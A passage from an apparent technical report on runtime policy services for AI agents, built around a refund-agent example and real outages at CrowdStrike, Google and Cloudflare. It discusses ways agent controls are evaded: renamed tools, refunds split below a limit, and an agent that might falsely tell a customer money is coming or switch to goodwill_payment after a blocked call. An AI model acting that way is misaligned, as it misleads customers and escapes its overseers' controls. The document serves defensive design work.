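With testing, the five-hour redeployment exposes only about three times as many calls as the remote update, and the 55-minute redeployment only about a third more. With the remote update, the slower team still exposes 105,800 fewer calls, the same reduction as without testing. The company could test a remote change for more than four hours and expose no more calls than it would with an untested five-hour redeployment.

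Two hours may be more than a change from 1,000 to 500 needs, but it may not be enough for a written rule that a model interprets. Speed is valuable mainly when the company is surprised, for example by a wave of fraudulent refund requests. If the company plans the change a month ahead, it can start either method early enough.

### Do fifty agents mean fifty tickets?

Sheth claimed that one policy update across fifty agents becomes fifty engineering tickets. The actual number depends on where those agents get the limit being changed.

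| Where fifty separately built agents get the limit | Edits | Releases |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent's own code | 50 | 50 |
| A shared library | 1, plus 50 version upgrades | 50 |
| A shared database of settings | 1 | 0 |
| A policy service, with one shared rule | 1 | 0 |
| A policy service, with a copy of the rule for each agent | 50, in a dashboard | 0 |

Sheth is right about agents that each have the limit in their own code. If the agents share a library instead, one developer changes the limit there, and software can write the fifty upgrades. In December 2025, the hosting company Vercel offered something similar to customers who had to replace a flawed library. Vercel's *Our $1 million hacker challenge for React2Shell* describes a command that helped repair affected applications and an AI agent that automatically proposed the code changes. If tests and releases are also automatic, each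 team may only have to approve its upgrade.

Fifty releases are still needed, though, and the policy doesn't apply everywhere until the slowest team has made its release. If the fifty teams were typical of DORA's sample, about 22 of them would need more than a week for a routine change. This delay is a better argument for a central service than the number of tickets, but it supports a shared settings database just as well. Splunk's version of Agent Control handles edits worse than either because it keeps separate copies of each rule.

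Moving to a policy service also starts with about fifty tickets, since every agent needs the package, the startup call and the hooks. Suppose this takes two days per agent, or 100 days of work, and changing a policy in code takes half a day per agent, or 25 days. The service would then save as much work as its installation took after four policy changes. If the agents already share a guardrail library, the company can put the connection to the service in that library and upgrade the agents one last time.

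### Changes that still need a release

Strands Agents describes safety rules that can "evolve independently of agent deployments". That is true of a new number in an existing rule, but several other changes to a policy involve the agent's code:

- **New hooks.** A developer has to add one to `goodwill_payment` before any rule can reach it, unless a plugin or gateway already covers the tool.
- **New fields.** A higher limit for long-standing customers needs the customer's status, which the hook on `refund` may not send.
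- **Upgrades of the client package.** A company can skip many of the frequent new versions of Agent Control's package, but it shouldn't skip one that repairs a security flaw.
- **Some evaluators.** The finance team can change the settings of an evaluator remotely, but a new kind of test is new code. Somebody has to install it on the policy server, or in every agent if the rule runs there.
- **Some verdicts.** In the Strands integration, steering needs its own component in the agent. A team that installed only the plugin for blocking would have to release a new version before it could use a steer rule.

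A rule may also depend on the prompt. In Strands Agents' banking example, the steer rule can correct the email because the system prompt tells the agent to write a draft before calling the sending tool. If a developer removes that instruction, the agent might write the email directly into the tool call, which the steer rule doesn't check.

These exceptions can cancel much of the saving. If one policy change in four needs the five-hour redeployment and the others take six minutes, an average of 28,650 calls per change run under the old limit, 13 times as many as with a purely remote update.

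### What the service itself costs

The company has to run the policy service or pay someone else to. Strands Agents' demonstration starts a separate Agent Control server with a single command, which is enough for a trial. In production, the company would also need backups, monitoring, control over who may edit rules, someone on call for outages, and a second copy of the service for testing policies.

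AWS runs this part for its customers. It made its policy feature generally available in thirteen regions on March 3, 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). Customers must still use AWS's gateway and either write their rules in Cedar or have AWS translate them from plain English.

Outages may cost more than the server. If the service checks every refund, fails closed and is available 99.9% of the time, it would be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month and block about 17,000 refund calls. Under the earlier assumptions, one remote limit change a month prevents only about 1,060 unwanted refunds. A late refund usually does less harm than a wrong one because the customer can try again, but a company that rarely changes its limits could easily lose more from outages than it gains from remote updates. Keeping policy snapshots in the agents reduces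 the cost of outages.

### Firewall rules for the React flaw

A real emergency of this kind affected React, a software library for building websites, in December 2025. Part of React can run on the server, and security researcher Lachlan Davidson found that an attacker could make that part run the attacker's own code by sending a specially written web request, without logging in. The flaw, CVE-2025-55182, was nicknamed React2Shell and received the highest possible severity score, 10 out of 10. To remove it, companies had to upgrade React and redeploy their applications.

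Meanwhile, they could use a web application firewall, which checks requests before they reach the application and blocks those that match its rules. Like a gateway in front of an agent's tools, it can get a new rule without any change to the code behind it. React (2025) and Cloudflare (2025), whose network carries the traffic of many websites, give these dates:

1. On November 29, Davidson reported the flaw.
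2. On December 1, the React team had a fix and began working with hosting providers.
3. On December 2, at 5 p.m. GMT, Cloudflare switched on a rule that blocked the attack.
4. On December 3, the React team released the fix and made the flaw public.

Cloudflare's customers, including those who paid nothing, therefore had some protection the day before they could download the fix. Cloudflare saw no attempts to use the flaw before the announcement, but its *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* reports scanning and attacks within hours of it. By December 11, requests had matched the two main rules 582 million times. Many of those requests were probably harmless, since several of the busiest senders identified themselves as security teams' scanners. Vercel's count is more informative because it covers attempts against applications that were running a vulnerable version. Its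 firewall blocked over 6 million of these.

React's team contacted hosting providers on December 1, and Cloudflare's rule took effect late the next afternoon. People probably spent most of that time understanding the flaw and writing the rule rather than distributing it. Analysis and rule-writing are part of L in the formula, and a faster control plane doesn't shorten them.

Some customers also had to act themselves. Microsoft told users of its Azure firewall how to add a custom rule and recommended trying it in a test environment first, because the rule was set to block traffic.

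### What the firewall rules missed

A firewall rule has to recognize an attack from the text of a request, which attackers can disguise. Vercel offered $50,000 for every new technique that got past its rules; 116 researchers took part, and Vercel paid $1 million for 20 techniques. It issued 20 firewall updates in the first 48 hours, and its average response time fell from two hours to thirty minutes. No company could have asked thousands of customers to redeploy twenty times in two days, so this is strong evidence for remote updates. It is also evidence that the first version of the rule could be evaded in many ways. Cloudflare also had to add a rule for requests that evaded its original one, and its hurried work on the flaw led to an outage on December 5, as Security Boulevard's *Cloudflare Forces Widespread Outage to Mitigate Exploitation of Maximum Severity Vulnerability* (2025) reported.

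Vercel then added protection inside the applications it hosts. This second layer blocks the operation that the attack needs to run its code, rather than looking for suspicious text. It covers 96% of Vercel's traffic and records any attack that reaches it. Based on those records, Vercel calls its firewall "extraordinarily effective", but it doesn't say how many attacks got through.

The rules also covered only traffic that passed through the firewall, and only the flaws their writers knew about. Cloudflare's *WAF Release* (2025) added rules on December 11 for two related flaws, one that could reveal an application's source code and one that could freeze its server. Some flaws may not suit a firewall rule. In May 2026, Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* (2026) listed one that let requests skip an application's own checks. Cloudflare was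 still investigating whether any rule could block such requests safely and effectively.

Attackers used the React2Shell flaw to break into real systems. Kino and Yano (2026), in *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell*, describe a case from Japan in which several groups exploited it, and they warn that a defaced website may hide more serious damage. React, Cloudflare and Vercel told customers to upgrade even if they had a firewall.

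Lowering the refund company's limit is easier because it takes only a new rule, with no patch to follow. The company's situation is closer to React's if its `refund` function adds shipping after the check. A rule could temporarily lower the limit to $450 to leave room for the shipping fee, but that would block some valid refunds, and a developer would still have to fix the function and redeploy the agent.

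## How are duties divided between developers and policy teams?

In Sheth's division of work, developers place the hooks and policy teams decide what the hooks enforce. When the refund company lowers its limit, people also have to describe the refund tool accurately, approve the new limit, keep the policy service running and deal with customers whose valid refunds it blocks.

Agent Control's supporters differ on who writes the rules. Sheth's launch post quotes Ryan Coleman, an AWS product manager for Strands Agents, who praises the product for letting developers manage safety rules across their agents. In that arrangement, developers both build the agents and manage their safety rules.

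The refund company might assign the work like this:

| Duty | Likely owner | A typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Place the hooks | Developers, or the seller of a purchased agent | `goodwill_payment` has no hook |
| Describe the tools | Developers | Nobody mentions that the amount is in cents |
| Write the rules | Finance team | Someone types 5000 instead of 500 |
| Approve the rules | A finance or compliance employee who didn't write them | The approver doesn't read the change |
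| Run the control plane | Operations team | The service goes down and refunds stop |
| Answer for a wrong block | The rule's named owner | Finance and the developers blame each other |

Companies easily forget the last duty. In Sheth's story about the deleted database table, the alert went off at 3 a.m. on a Saturday, and the operations engineers had no written procedure for a misbehaving agent, so they shut the agent down. A policy service would let engineers switch off one bad rule instead, but only if someone had given them permission.

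When a policy wrongly blocks an action, it may also be unclear who made the mistake. Agent Control lets one policy combine tests from several companies, such as a Galileo model for abusive language and an Nvidia product for off-topic requests, so the finance team could own a rule whose test neither it nor the developers can inspect. The company still needs one person who can make an exception. Agent Control's error for a denied call includes the rule's name, so developers can work out whom to contact if the name includes the team, as in `finance-refund-limit`.

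### Separation of duties

Sheth describes a division of labor in which each team does the work it knows best. Separation of duties, a stricter idea from auditing and computer security, means that no one person should be able to complete a sensitive change alone. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes it as control AC-5 in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53, 2020). AC-5 requires an organization to identify which duties different people must hold and to set access permissions that keep those duties apart. NIST leaves the choice of duties to the organization, but writing and approving a sensitive rule are an obvious pair to separate.

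The refund company could divide the labor as Sheth suggests and still have no separation of duties. A finance employee who can change the limit without anyone else's approval could raise it to $50,000, have a friend request a refund, and restore the limit within an hour. A developer who can release code without approval could do the same damage by removing the hook from `refund`. The company needs a second person to approve both kinds of change.

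During a wave of fraud, the company can lose money while it waits for that person. It could require two people to raise the limit but let one person lower it. But lowering the limit to zero would stop all refunds, so a reduction made by one person could expire after a few hours unless a colleague confirms it.

### What Agent Control's keys enforce

Agent Control's server has separate settings for agent keys and admin keys, which are secret codes that a program presents to gain access. The introductory page doesn't list what each key permits, but presumably an agent key lets a process register and request verdicts, while editing rules requires an admin key. If so, someone who stole the key from one of the 200 agent processes couldn't use it to raise the limit. The company can check this by trying to create a rule with an agent key.

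It must also turn the keys on. The quick-start command launches the server without any, which the same page calls dangerous for real use.

Admin keys don't provide separation of duties. The project's example setup script creates a rule and attaches it to an agent in a single run, with no step for a second person's approval. If several people share one admin key, the server can't identify which of them made a change. Anyone with the password to the server's database, such as a member of the operations team, could probably also edit a stored rule without using a key.

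The company can add the approval step itself. It could keep the rules in files, require a second person to approve each edit, and give the only admin key to the software that publishes approved files. The finance team could then no longer edit rules in the dashboard, which Splunk promotes as a way for non-technical teams to configure safety "without touching code".

Other products divide access differently. Splunk says that in its version, an agent uses the same key for its activity logs and for Agent Control unless the deployment has a separate one. A company should check whether that shared key can also edit rules. *Manage Access Policies*, from the data-streaming software company Redpanda, describes built-in roles, of which only Admin gives any access to agents. Everyone else needs a policy that grants specific permissions. Redpanda's *Agentic Data Plane* has separate permissions for updating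 a budget and updating an agent's kill switch, so an engineer on night duty could be allowed to change the switch but not the budget.

NIST's explanation of AC-5 also recommends that people who administer access controls not administer the audit records. Agent Control can send its record of each check to an outside monitoring system, where the people who write rules couldn't alter it. These records cover only what the rules did, so the company also needs a record of who edited the rules.

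### The unauthorized change to Grok's prompt

On May 14, 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when replying to unrelated posts on the social network X. In a statement on X the next day, xAI said that someone had changed Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, and that the new text directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI called the change unauthorized and a violation of its internal policies.

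xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, and the person got around it. The company didn't name the person or explain how they did it. But its systems evidently allowed someone to put a new prompt into production without the required review. People were supposed to follow the process, but they could publish without it.

The statement promised three changes:

- xAI would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, so that the public could examine every change.
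- It would add checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review.
- A team would watch for bad answers around the clock, in case automated systems missed them.

Only the added checks separate duties. Publishing the prompts helps outsiders notice a bad change if the published text matches the text in use. The monitoring team shortens the response time.

Editing a remotely stored prompt or a rule on a policy service can change an agent's behavior everywhere without a release, and so without the other people a release usually involves. When the refund company redeployed its agent, a colleague's review took two of the five hours. If the company moves its limit to a policy service and doesn't set up a new review there, part of the time it saves will come from skipping that colleague's review.

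Reviewing only one kind of change can also let harmful changes of other kinds through. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages, and xAI blamed an update, live for 16 hours, to code upstream of the bot.

### Tool names as a contract

Even a well-reviewed rule depends on details that developers control, such as the names of the tool and its inputs. These details form a contract between the teams, even if it is unwritten. A developer who breaks it may get no warning, because the agent's own code still works.

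Dapr's *Hooks and Human-in-the-Loop*, the documentation for an open-source agent framework, has an example hook that looks for a step named exactly `drop_table`. That check is in the agent's code, so a developer who renames the tool can find it by searching for the old name. If the check were on a policy service instead, the developer might not have permission to read it.

The contract should also cover units. Suppose `amount` is in dollars and the rule denies refunds above 500. If developers switch to cents but keep the name, a refund of $5.01 arrives as 501, and the rule denies it. The reverse change is worse, because a limit set at 50,000 cents then allows refunds of up to $50,000 instead of $500. Checking names and data types would not catch either mistake, since the input is still a number called `amount`.

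Developers and policy teams also have to agree on the agent's name, because Agent Control attaches rules to agents by name. Its plugin for Strands Agents must use the same name that the developer gave to `init`. If developers rename the agent in both places, the server may treat it as a new agent with no rules.

### Renaming the refund tool

Suppose the developers rename `refund` to `issue_refund` to make room for a new tool called `check_refund`. They update the code, the tests and the system prompt, and the agent works in their trials. The rule still names `refund`. Then a customer asks for $700:

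1. The model calls `issue_refund` with an amount of 700.
2. The hook sends the tool's name and the amount to the decision point.
3. The decision point compares the name with the refund rule, which doesn't match.
4. The verdict depends on the rest of the policy, including its default.

| Policy | $400 refund | $700 refund |
|---|---|---|
| Allow by default, deny `refund` above $500 | Allow | Allow |
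| Deny by default, permit `refund` up to $500 | Deny | Deny |
| Deny by default, permit every tool, forbid `refund` above $500 | Allow | Allow |

Default deny doesn't help in the last policy, because the broad permit covers the new name and the forbid doesn't.

If the new version replaces the old one evenly over an hour, it handles about half of that hour's 24,000 refund calls. If one call in a hundred is for an amount between $500 and $1,000, default allow lets through about 120 unwanted refunds in that hour. After that, four more go through every minute until somebody notices, which might not happen until the finance team closes its monthly accounts.

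Under default deny with the narrow permit, all 12,000 calls would fail if the release continued, but complaints would probably lead the company to stop it early. For payments, blocking every call is better than missing a rule, but for an agent that books urgent medical appointments, it could do more harm.

The teams can avoid both outcomes by making the change in this order:

1. The finance team changes the rule to cover both names. In Rego, the condition becomes `input.tool.name in {"refund", "issue_refund"}`.
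2. The teams confirm that the new rule has reached the agents. Redpanda warns that saving a policy doesn't guarantee that the enforcement points have it yet.
3. The developers release the new version.
4. When the last old process has stopped, the finance team removes the old name.

This works only if the developers tell the finance team beforehand. A rule could instead refer to a label such as "sends money", which Microsoft's format can include with each tool. Renaming the tool would then not affect the rule, as long as developers kept the label.

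### Registering steps with the server

Agent Control can record part of this contract. When an agent starts, the `init` function can send the server a list of step schemas, which describe the agent's steps. The `conflict_mode` setting determines what happens if a registration conflicts with what the server already has. It can be "strict" or "overwrite" (the default).

Agent Control's Python documentation doesn't define the "overwrite" and "strict" modes. Going by their names, "overwrite" replaces the stored description with the new one, and "strict" rejects a registration whose description doesn't match the stored one.

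If that is right, the default does little to catch the renaming. The first new process would replace `refund` with `issue_refund` in the server's records, and the release would continue. Old and new processes run side by side for an hour, so an old process that restarted in that hour could restore the old description.

In strict mode, the first new process would fail to register. The developers would have to find out why, which might remind them to call the finance team. But strict mode might also reject harmless changes, such as a new optional input. The company would have to decide whether an agent that can't register should start.

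Judging by their names, neither mode checks whether the rules still match the tools. The server may lack the information to check this, since the list of steps is optional and the project's own setup script sends an empty list. AWS's check of a new Cedar rule can't catch a tool that developers rename later.

The refund company could write the missing check itself. Before each release, the check would compare the tools in the new version with the policy and stop the release if a rule named a tool that no longer existed or if a tool that pays money had no rule.

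### Four checks before an upgrade

In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) propose a broader set of checks for robots whose skills come as separate software modules. A new version of a module can't replace the old one until the system has compared them in four ways.

| Check | What it examines | The renamed refund tool |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Inputs, outputs, conditions of use and dependencies | The model can call it, so it probably passes |
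| Policy | Whether current rules cover what the new version can do | No refund rule covers `issue_refund` |
| Behavior | Success, timing, retries and violations in trial runs | The agent pays $700 refunds that it used to refuse |
| Recovery | Whether the system can stop safely and restore the old version | Passes if the old version is still available |

The policy check would help the refund company most. It estimates what share of the module's possible behavior the current rules constrain. The new version fails if that share is too low or if any high-risk action has no rule. A version with an interface problem is rejected immediately, while one with a policy problem can be rejected or sent to a person for review, depending on where the robot works.

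Qin and colleagues also give a reason not to rely on developers to announce such changes. They cite earlier research that found changes that could break other programs in about a third of software library releases, even though version numbers are supposed to warn of them.

Tests of the design used simulated robots that handle objects, with six rounds of upgrades and 15 repetitions. When new versions replaced old ones without checks, the rate of unsafe activations reached 60% by the last round. With the full process there were none, but the robots completed 67.4% of tasks instead of 72.9%. The full process also included trial runs and monitoring, so these results don't show how much the policy check contributed. The tests also didn't involve language-model agents making payments.

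### When the agent itself changes

Developers can also change the agent without changing its tools. Suppose the finance team allows refunds up to $500 after watching the agent work for a month, and the developers then switch to a cheaper model. The tool names and the rule stay the same, but the finance team has never seen the new model handle refunds.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, argue that permission should sometimes lapse in such cases. In their design, a person who grants an agent authority sets in advance a ceiling on what the agent may ever do under the grant and a list of the kinds of change that leave the grant in force. They call this list the transition envelope.

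Below the ceiling, the agent's authority can shrink at any time but can grow only if conditions in the grant hold. Whatever anyone proposes, the system keeps only the part within the ceiling:

active authority = proposed authority ∩ ceiling

For a refund limit, this means taking the smaller number. If the ceiling is $1,000 and a proposal would allow $1,500, the limit is $1,000. Only a new grant can raise the ceiling.

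The list of permitted changes applies regardless of the refund amount. If the list allows edits to the prompt but not a new model, switching models suspends the grant before the next refund, even one for $20.

Zhang and Zhang describe six kinds of change that could make a grant out of date:

- a new model, new instructions or new memory
- new tools or access
- a new sub-agent
- a move to another phase of the task
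- untrusted text that becomes a lasting instruction
- a change to the enforcement itself, such as a weaker approval rule

A coding agent that moves from testing a program to publishing it may keep the same model and tools, but its next mistake could affect every user. A check for changed tools would miss this. Suspending the grant after any change would catch more risky changes, but would also stop the agent for many harmless ones.

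They also object to using an agent's good performance as a reason to raise its ceiling. The agent may help produce its own record of success, and a month of correct $40 refunds doesn't show that it would resist a customer who tried to trick it into paying $5,000. A good record may justify moving the limit closer to the ceiling, but a person has to decide whether to raise the ceiling itself.

At the refund company, this would give the finance team a say in changes that developers usually consider theirs to make. The finance team would have to approve a new model before it could pay anyone. That seems reasonable, but if the developers edited the prompt every week and each edit suspended the grant, refunds would stop every week until someone in finance responded.

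Zhang and Zhang haven't measured how often grants would lapse unnecessarily. They prove that an agent can't exceed its ceiling by changing, under assumptions including that every protected action passes through the monitor and that the monitor doesn't underestimate what the action does. The refund tool that adds a $40 shipping fee after the check would break that last assumption.

### Should one team own all the rules?

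Suppose the refund company now has fifty agents, run by separate teams for products such as electronics, clothing and gift cards. If the finance team owns every refund rule, customers get the same treatment from all fifty. An auditor who asks about the refund limit can read one rule instead of fifty codebases. Agent Control's developers similarly complain that checks scattered through code are hard to audit.

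Central ownership also keeps the decision away from people with a deadline. A team about to launch its agent has a reason to loosen a rule that blocks the agent, while the finance team is under less pressure to do so.

However, the finance team may know too little about what each agent does. Laptops often cost $700, so a $500 limit would block many ordinary electronics refunds. If the finance team takes two days to approve an exception, customers wait, and the electronics developers may look for a way around the rule. They could have the agent split a $700 refund into two of $350, which would satisfy the rule but defeat its purpose.

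Central rules can also make failures harder to explain. If the finance team lowers the limit at 2 p.m. and refunds drop, the electronics developers will probably search their own code first, even though they haven't released anything that day. Agent Control's Strands plugin can run a function the developers choose at every violation, such as one that logs it. Those logs would lead them to the new limit, but wouldn't reveal a rule that had stopped matching, because such a rule produces no violations. A shared chronological list of code releases and policy changes would help in both cases.

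One compromise is to let local teams add rules that tighten the central ones but never loosen them. For a refund limit:

limit in force = the smaller of the central limit and the local limit

The gift-card team could then set a limit of $100 without asking anyone. Cedar suits this arrangement because a forbid overrides any permit. In Redpanda, a forbid also overrides whatever a role has granted. The finance team would write the forbids and make sure local teams couldn't edit them. Splunk instead uses separate copies, and it describes nothing that would keep an attached copy at least as strict as the original.

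Rules that can only tighten the central limit don't help the electronics team, which needs a higher one. The finance team could solve this by setting the central limit at $1,000 and letting each team choose its own limit below that. Electronics might choose $900 and clothing $300. Raising the central limit would still take two people in finance, but a team could change its own limit the same afternoon. Only refunds above $1,000 would need an exception from finance.

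The auditor would then have up to fifty local limits to read, though none could exceed $1,000. Some teams might set theirs to the maximum to avoid complaints. The finance team could find them by listing the local limits each month and asking each team at $1,000 how often it makes refunds that large.

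## What can go wrong when safety rules change at runtime?

Suppose the finance team wants to lower the refund limit to $500 but types the wrong number of zeros. The limit becomes $50 or $5,000, and all 200 agent processes apply it within about a minute. If someone leaves the limit blank, the program that tests the rule might crash. The policy service can also go down, or an outsider can get a key that lets them edit the rules.

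These five failures differ in how far they spread and how people notice them:

| Failure | At the refund company | How far it spreads | How people notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A valid rule blocks legitimate work | The limit is $50 | Every agent that uses the rule | Complaints and a jump in denials, probably within minutes |
| A valid rule permits harm | The limit is $5,000 | Every agent that uses the rule | Perhaps only in the monthly accounts |
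| A malformed rule crashes its evaluator | The limit is blank | Everything that loads the rule, sometimes including calls the rule doesn't cover | Errors at once, though the cause may be unclear |
| The decision service is unavailable | The policy server is down | Every call that needs the server | At once if agents fail closed, perhaps never if they fail open |
| Someone compromises the control plane | An outsider raises the limit | Every agent that the service controls | Perhaps never from the service's own records |

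Software can reject a blank refund limit, but not a limit of $5,000 that should have been $50, because both are valid numbers. At the earlier rate of four unwanted refunds a minute, the $5,000 limit would let through 5,760 a day, and the customers who get them have little reason to complain. People noticed the unauthorized change to Grok's prompt because the chatbot posts its answers in public, but usually only the customer sees what a refund agent does.

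### One rule for fifty agents

Suppose the company has fifty agents, each with its own copy of the limit, and every edit has a 1% chance of a typo. After someone edits each copy once, the chance that at least one agent has the wrong limit is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%, but an error in all fifty is practically impossible. If the agents share one rule, the chance of a typo is only 1%, but a typo would give all fifty agents the wrong limit.

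On average, the same number of agents end up with a wrong limit whether they share one rule or have separate copies (50 × 0.01 = 0.5). Mistakes in a shared rule are rarer, but each one affects all fifty agents, while a typo in one of Splunk's separate copies would affect only one. A shared rule also lets the company check one edit carefully instead of fifty, though people may skip the check if the edit is very easy to make.

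Outages are similar. Fifty agents that get their verdicts from one server all lose them when it stops.

### Four outages in comparable systems

Three companies have published detailed accounts of outages that began when a central service sent new rules, data or settings to running software. An agent control plane works in much the same way, though none of the outages involved AI agents.

CrowdStrike, which sells security software that runs on its customers' computers, explained its 2024 outage in *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). Google's outage affected Service Control, which checks requests to Google's cloud services. Ventrata, a Google customer, copied the full incident report into *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). Cloudflare had two outages within three weeks. Its chief executive described the first in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025), and the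 company published an account of the second on the day it happened, December 5 (Cloudflare, 2025).

| Outage | What changed | Spread | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 19, 2024 | Rules for detecting attacks | More than 8 million Windows computers | Over 97% of sensors back online after five days |
| Google, June 12, 2025 | Policy data about usage quotas | All regions | 40 minutes to turn off the faulty check, up to 2 hours 40 minutes to recover in one large region |
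| Cloudflare, November 18, 2025 | A data file for a model that detects bots | Most of its core traffic | About three hours for most services, under six for all |
| Cloudflare, December 5, 2025 | A setting that turned off some test rules | About 28% of its web traffic | 25 minutes |

The number of computers in the first row comes from TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*, and the recovery rate comes from CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). For November 18, Prince's timeline puts the main fix at 14:30 UTC, about three hours after the first errors at 11:28, but Cloudflare (2025) later said the failure lasted about two hours and ten minutes.

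### CrowdStrike's twenty-first field

CrowdStrike's program on each computer, called the sensor, gets new code only with a new version. Between versions, CrowdStrike sends it detection rules, which the company describes as "configuration data" rather than code. In February 2024, a new version of the sensor added a type of rule for attacks that abuse the ways Windows programs pass messages to one another. The failure developed like this:

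1. The definition of the new rule type listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values.
2. The tests and the first live rules accepted any value in field 21, so the sensor never had to read it.
3. On July 19, CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, one of which looked for a particular value in field 21.
4. CrowdStrike's validator approved them, because it relied on the definition with 21 fields.
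5. The sensor tried to read a value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

Microsoft's certification tests for each sensor version use the detection rules that exist at the time, so they couldn't have caught a problem with a rule that CrowdStrike wrote five months later.

The refund company could have the same mismatch if the policy service's description of `refund` includes the customer's status but the agents don't send it. Rules that don't use the status would work, but a new rule that does would fail. A validator that compares the new rule with the description would still approve it, so the company should test rules against what a running agent sends.

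The consequences would be much milder, though. CrowdStrike's sensor works partly inside the Windows kernel, so one bad read crashes the whole computer, and a computer that crashes on every restart has little chance to download a fix. In an agent written in Python, a missing value normally causes an error in one call. The company can also restart its own 200 processes, while CrowdStrike's sensors were on other companies' computers.

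CrowdStrike changed the validator so that rules could no longer look for particular values in field 21. It also corrected the code so that it supplied all 21 values, and made the sensor check the length of the list before reading from it. Its other remedies included sending new rules to a few computers first and letting customers control when they receive them.

### Google's blank fields

On May 29, 2025, Google added code to Service Control for extra quota checks, which limit how much each customer uses. Google released the code one region at a time, but the rollout couldn't reveal the code's flaw because the code ran only when a policy triggered it, and no policy did yet.

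On June 12, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, a policy with blank fields entered the database. Google called this an invalid automated update in its preliminary analysis, which one customer relayed in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*. Google's systems copied the policy worldwide within seconds. In every region, Service Control read the blank fields, crashed, restarted and crashed again.

Google's engineers were working on the problem within two minutes and found the cause within ten. The new code had an off switch, but they didn't have it ready until about 25 minutes after the problem began, and applying it everywhere took until 40 minutes. In some large regions, the restarting servers then all queried the database at once and overloaded it. Google had to restart them more slowly, and it now plans to make such servers wait a random, increasing time before each retry.

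The refund company's 200 processes probably wouldn't overload a policy server this way, but a company with tens of thousands of processes would need the random waits.

Google took about an hour to post its first public notice because its status page had gone down too. Some customers ran their monitoring on Google Cloud, so they lost their alerts along with their services. The refund company should make sure its alerts about blocked refunds don't depend on the policy service.

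One blank policy at Google stopped the services of unrelated companies, while the refund company's policy service could stop only that company's agents. But agents' responses to errors are harder to predict. An ordinary program that gets an error from Google usually retries or stops, whereas a language model whose `refund` call fails might tell the customer that the money is on its way, or try `goodwill_payment` instead.

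### Cloudflare's list of features

Cloudflare uses a model to score how likely each web request is to come from a bot. The model needs a list of features to consider, such as traits of the request. Every five minutes, a program builds this list from a database and sends it to Cloudflare's whole network.

On November 18, engineers changed the database's permissions so that its users could see more tables. The program that built the list hadn't specified which tables to read, so it began to get duplicates. The list normally had about 60 features, but with the duplicates it exceeded 200, the most the software on Cloudflare's servers could hold. The software crashed instead of rejecting the list and keeping the old one.

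Nobody had edited a rule, and the engineers were trying to make the database more secure. A company could guard its refund rules closely and still have the same problem with the data those rules use, such as a list of long-standing customers.

The cause was hard to find because only part of the database had the new permissions at first. Some lists were good and others bad, so the network failed, recovered and failed again. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's systems, went down at the same time by coincidence. Some engineers suspected an attack. An automated test had detected the problem within three minutes of the first errors, but the team wasn't confident that the list was to blame until 13:37 UTC, about two hours later. They stopped distributing new lists at 14:24 and put an older one in place at 14:30.

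Cloudflare was moving customers to a new version of its software at the time. The new version returned errors, while the old one kept working but gave every request a bot score of zero. As a result, customers who had told Cloudflare to block bots also blocked large numbers of real visitors. Their rules were valid and the software applied them correctly, but the score was wrong.

Most customers also couldn't log in to Cloudflare's dashboard, because the login page relied on another service that had failed. A customer whose rule was blocking real visitors may therefore have been unable to turn it off, though Prince doesn't discuss this. The refund company should check that its finance team can still log in and edit a rule when the agents or their gateway is down.

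A list of customers suspected of fraud could easily alternate between good and bad versions, because a program might rebuild it every few minutes. This is less likely with a refund limit, which people edit perhaps once a month.

### An off switch that caused an outage

On December 5, Cloudflare was still adding protection against the React flaw. It began gradually increasing how much of each request its firewall could examine, from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. An internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle the larger size, so engineers turned it off. The tool had no effect on customers' traffic, so turning it off must have seemed safe.

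Cloudflare's engineers used a different system for this step, one that sends changes to every server within seconds. The test tool depended on a rule that ran another set of rules. The engineers had often used their off switch on misbehaving rules, but never on a rule of this kind. The servers correctly skipped the rule, but then tried to read the results it would have produced. Those results didn't exist, and a bug that had been in the code for years made the servers return errors to visitors.

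Automated alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident after three minutes, and it reversed the change 21 minutes later. Only the older version of its software had the bug. In November, the newer version had returned errors instead, so a company can't assume that either old or new software will handle a bad change better.

Switching off a rule can cause problems, just as any other change can. If one of the refund company's rules uses another rule's result, the company should try disabling each of them before an emergency requires it.

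An agent that stops between two tool calls may have canceled an order without refunding it, whereas a web page that fails to load usually leaves nothing half done and the visitor can try again. After a 25-minute outage, the refund company's staff could spend days finding and completing the half-finished jobs.

Cloudflare has since completed a long engineering project that it says would have avoided both outages.

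All four outages stopped legitimate activity, so customers noticed them and the companies had to explain them. A detection rule that let attacks through for a week might never lead to a public account. The four cases are therefore weak evidence of how often a changed rule permits harm.

### Refunds, lookups and shutdowns

When an agent can't get a valid verdict, it can fail open and act anyway or fail closed and stop. Cloudflare's products did both on November 18. Access, which controls who can log in to a company's internal applications, failed closed. Most people who tried to log in couldn't, but nobody got in unchecked. Cloudflare's email filter failed open. It lost a source of information about senders and kept delivering mail, but caught less spam. Both choices seem reasonable, since an intruder can do far more damage than a spam message.

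For refunds, the company can compare the costs. Let p be the share of refund calls that the policy would deny, H the loss from each of those refunds, and D the cost of delaying a valid refund. Failing closed is cheaper when:

(1 − p) × D < p × H

Suppose the share of refund calls that should be blocked (p) is 1%, and the harm from each one that goes through (H) is $700. In a 25-minute outage, the agents make 10,000 refund calls. If they fail open, the company pays 100 refunds it didn't want, and if they fail closed, 9,900 customers with valid refunds wait. Failing closed is cheaper as long as each delay costs the company less than about $7. A short wait probably costs less than that, but a delay that leads to a customer support call might cost more.

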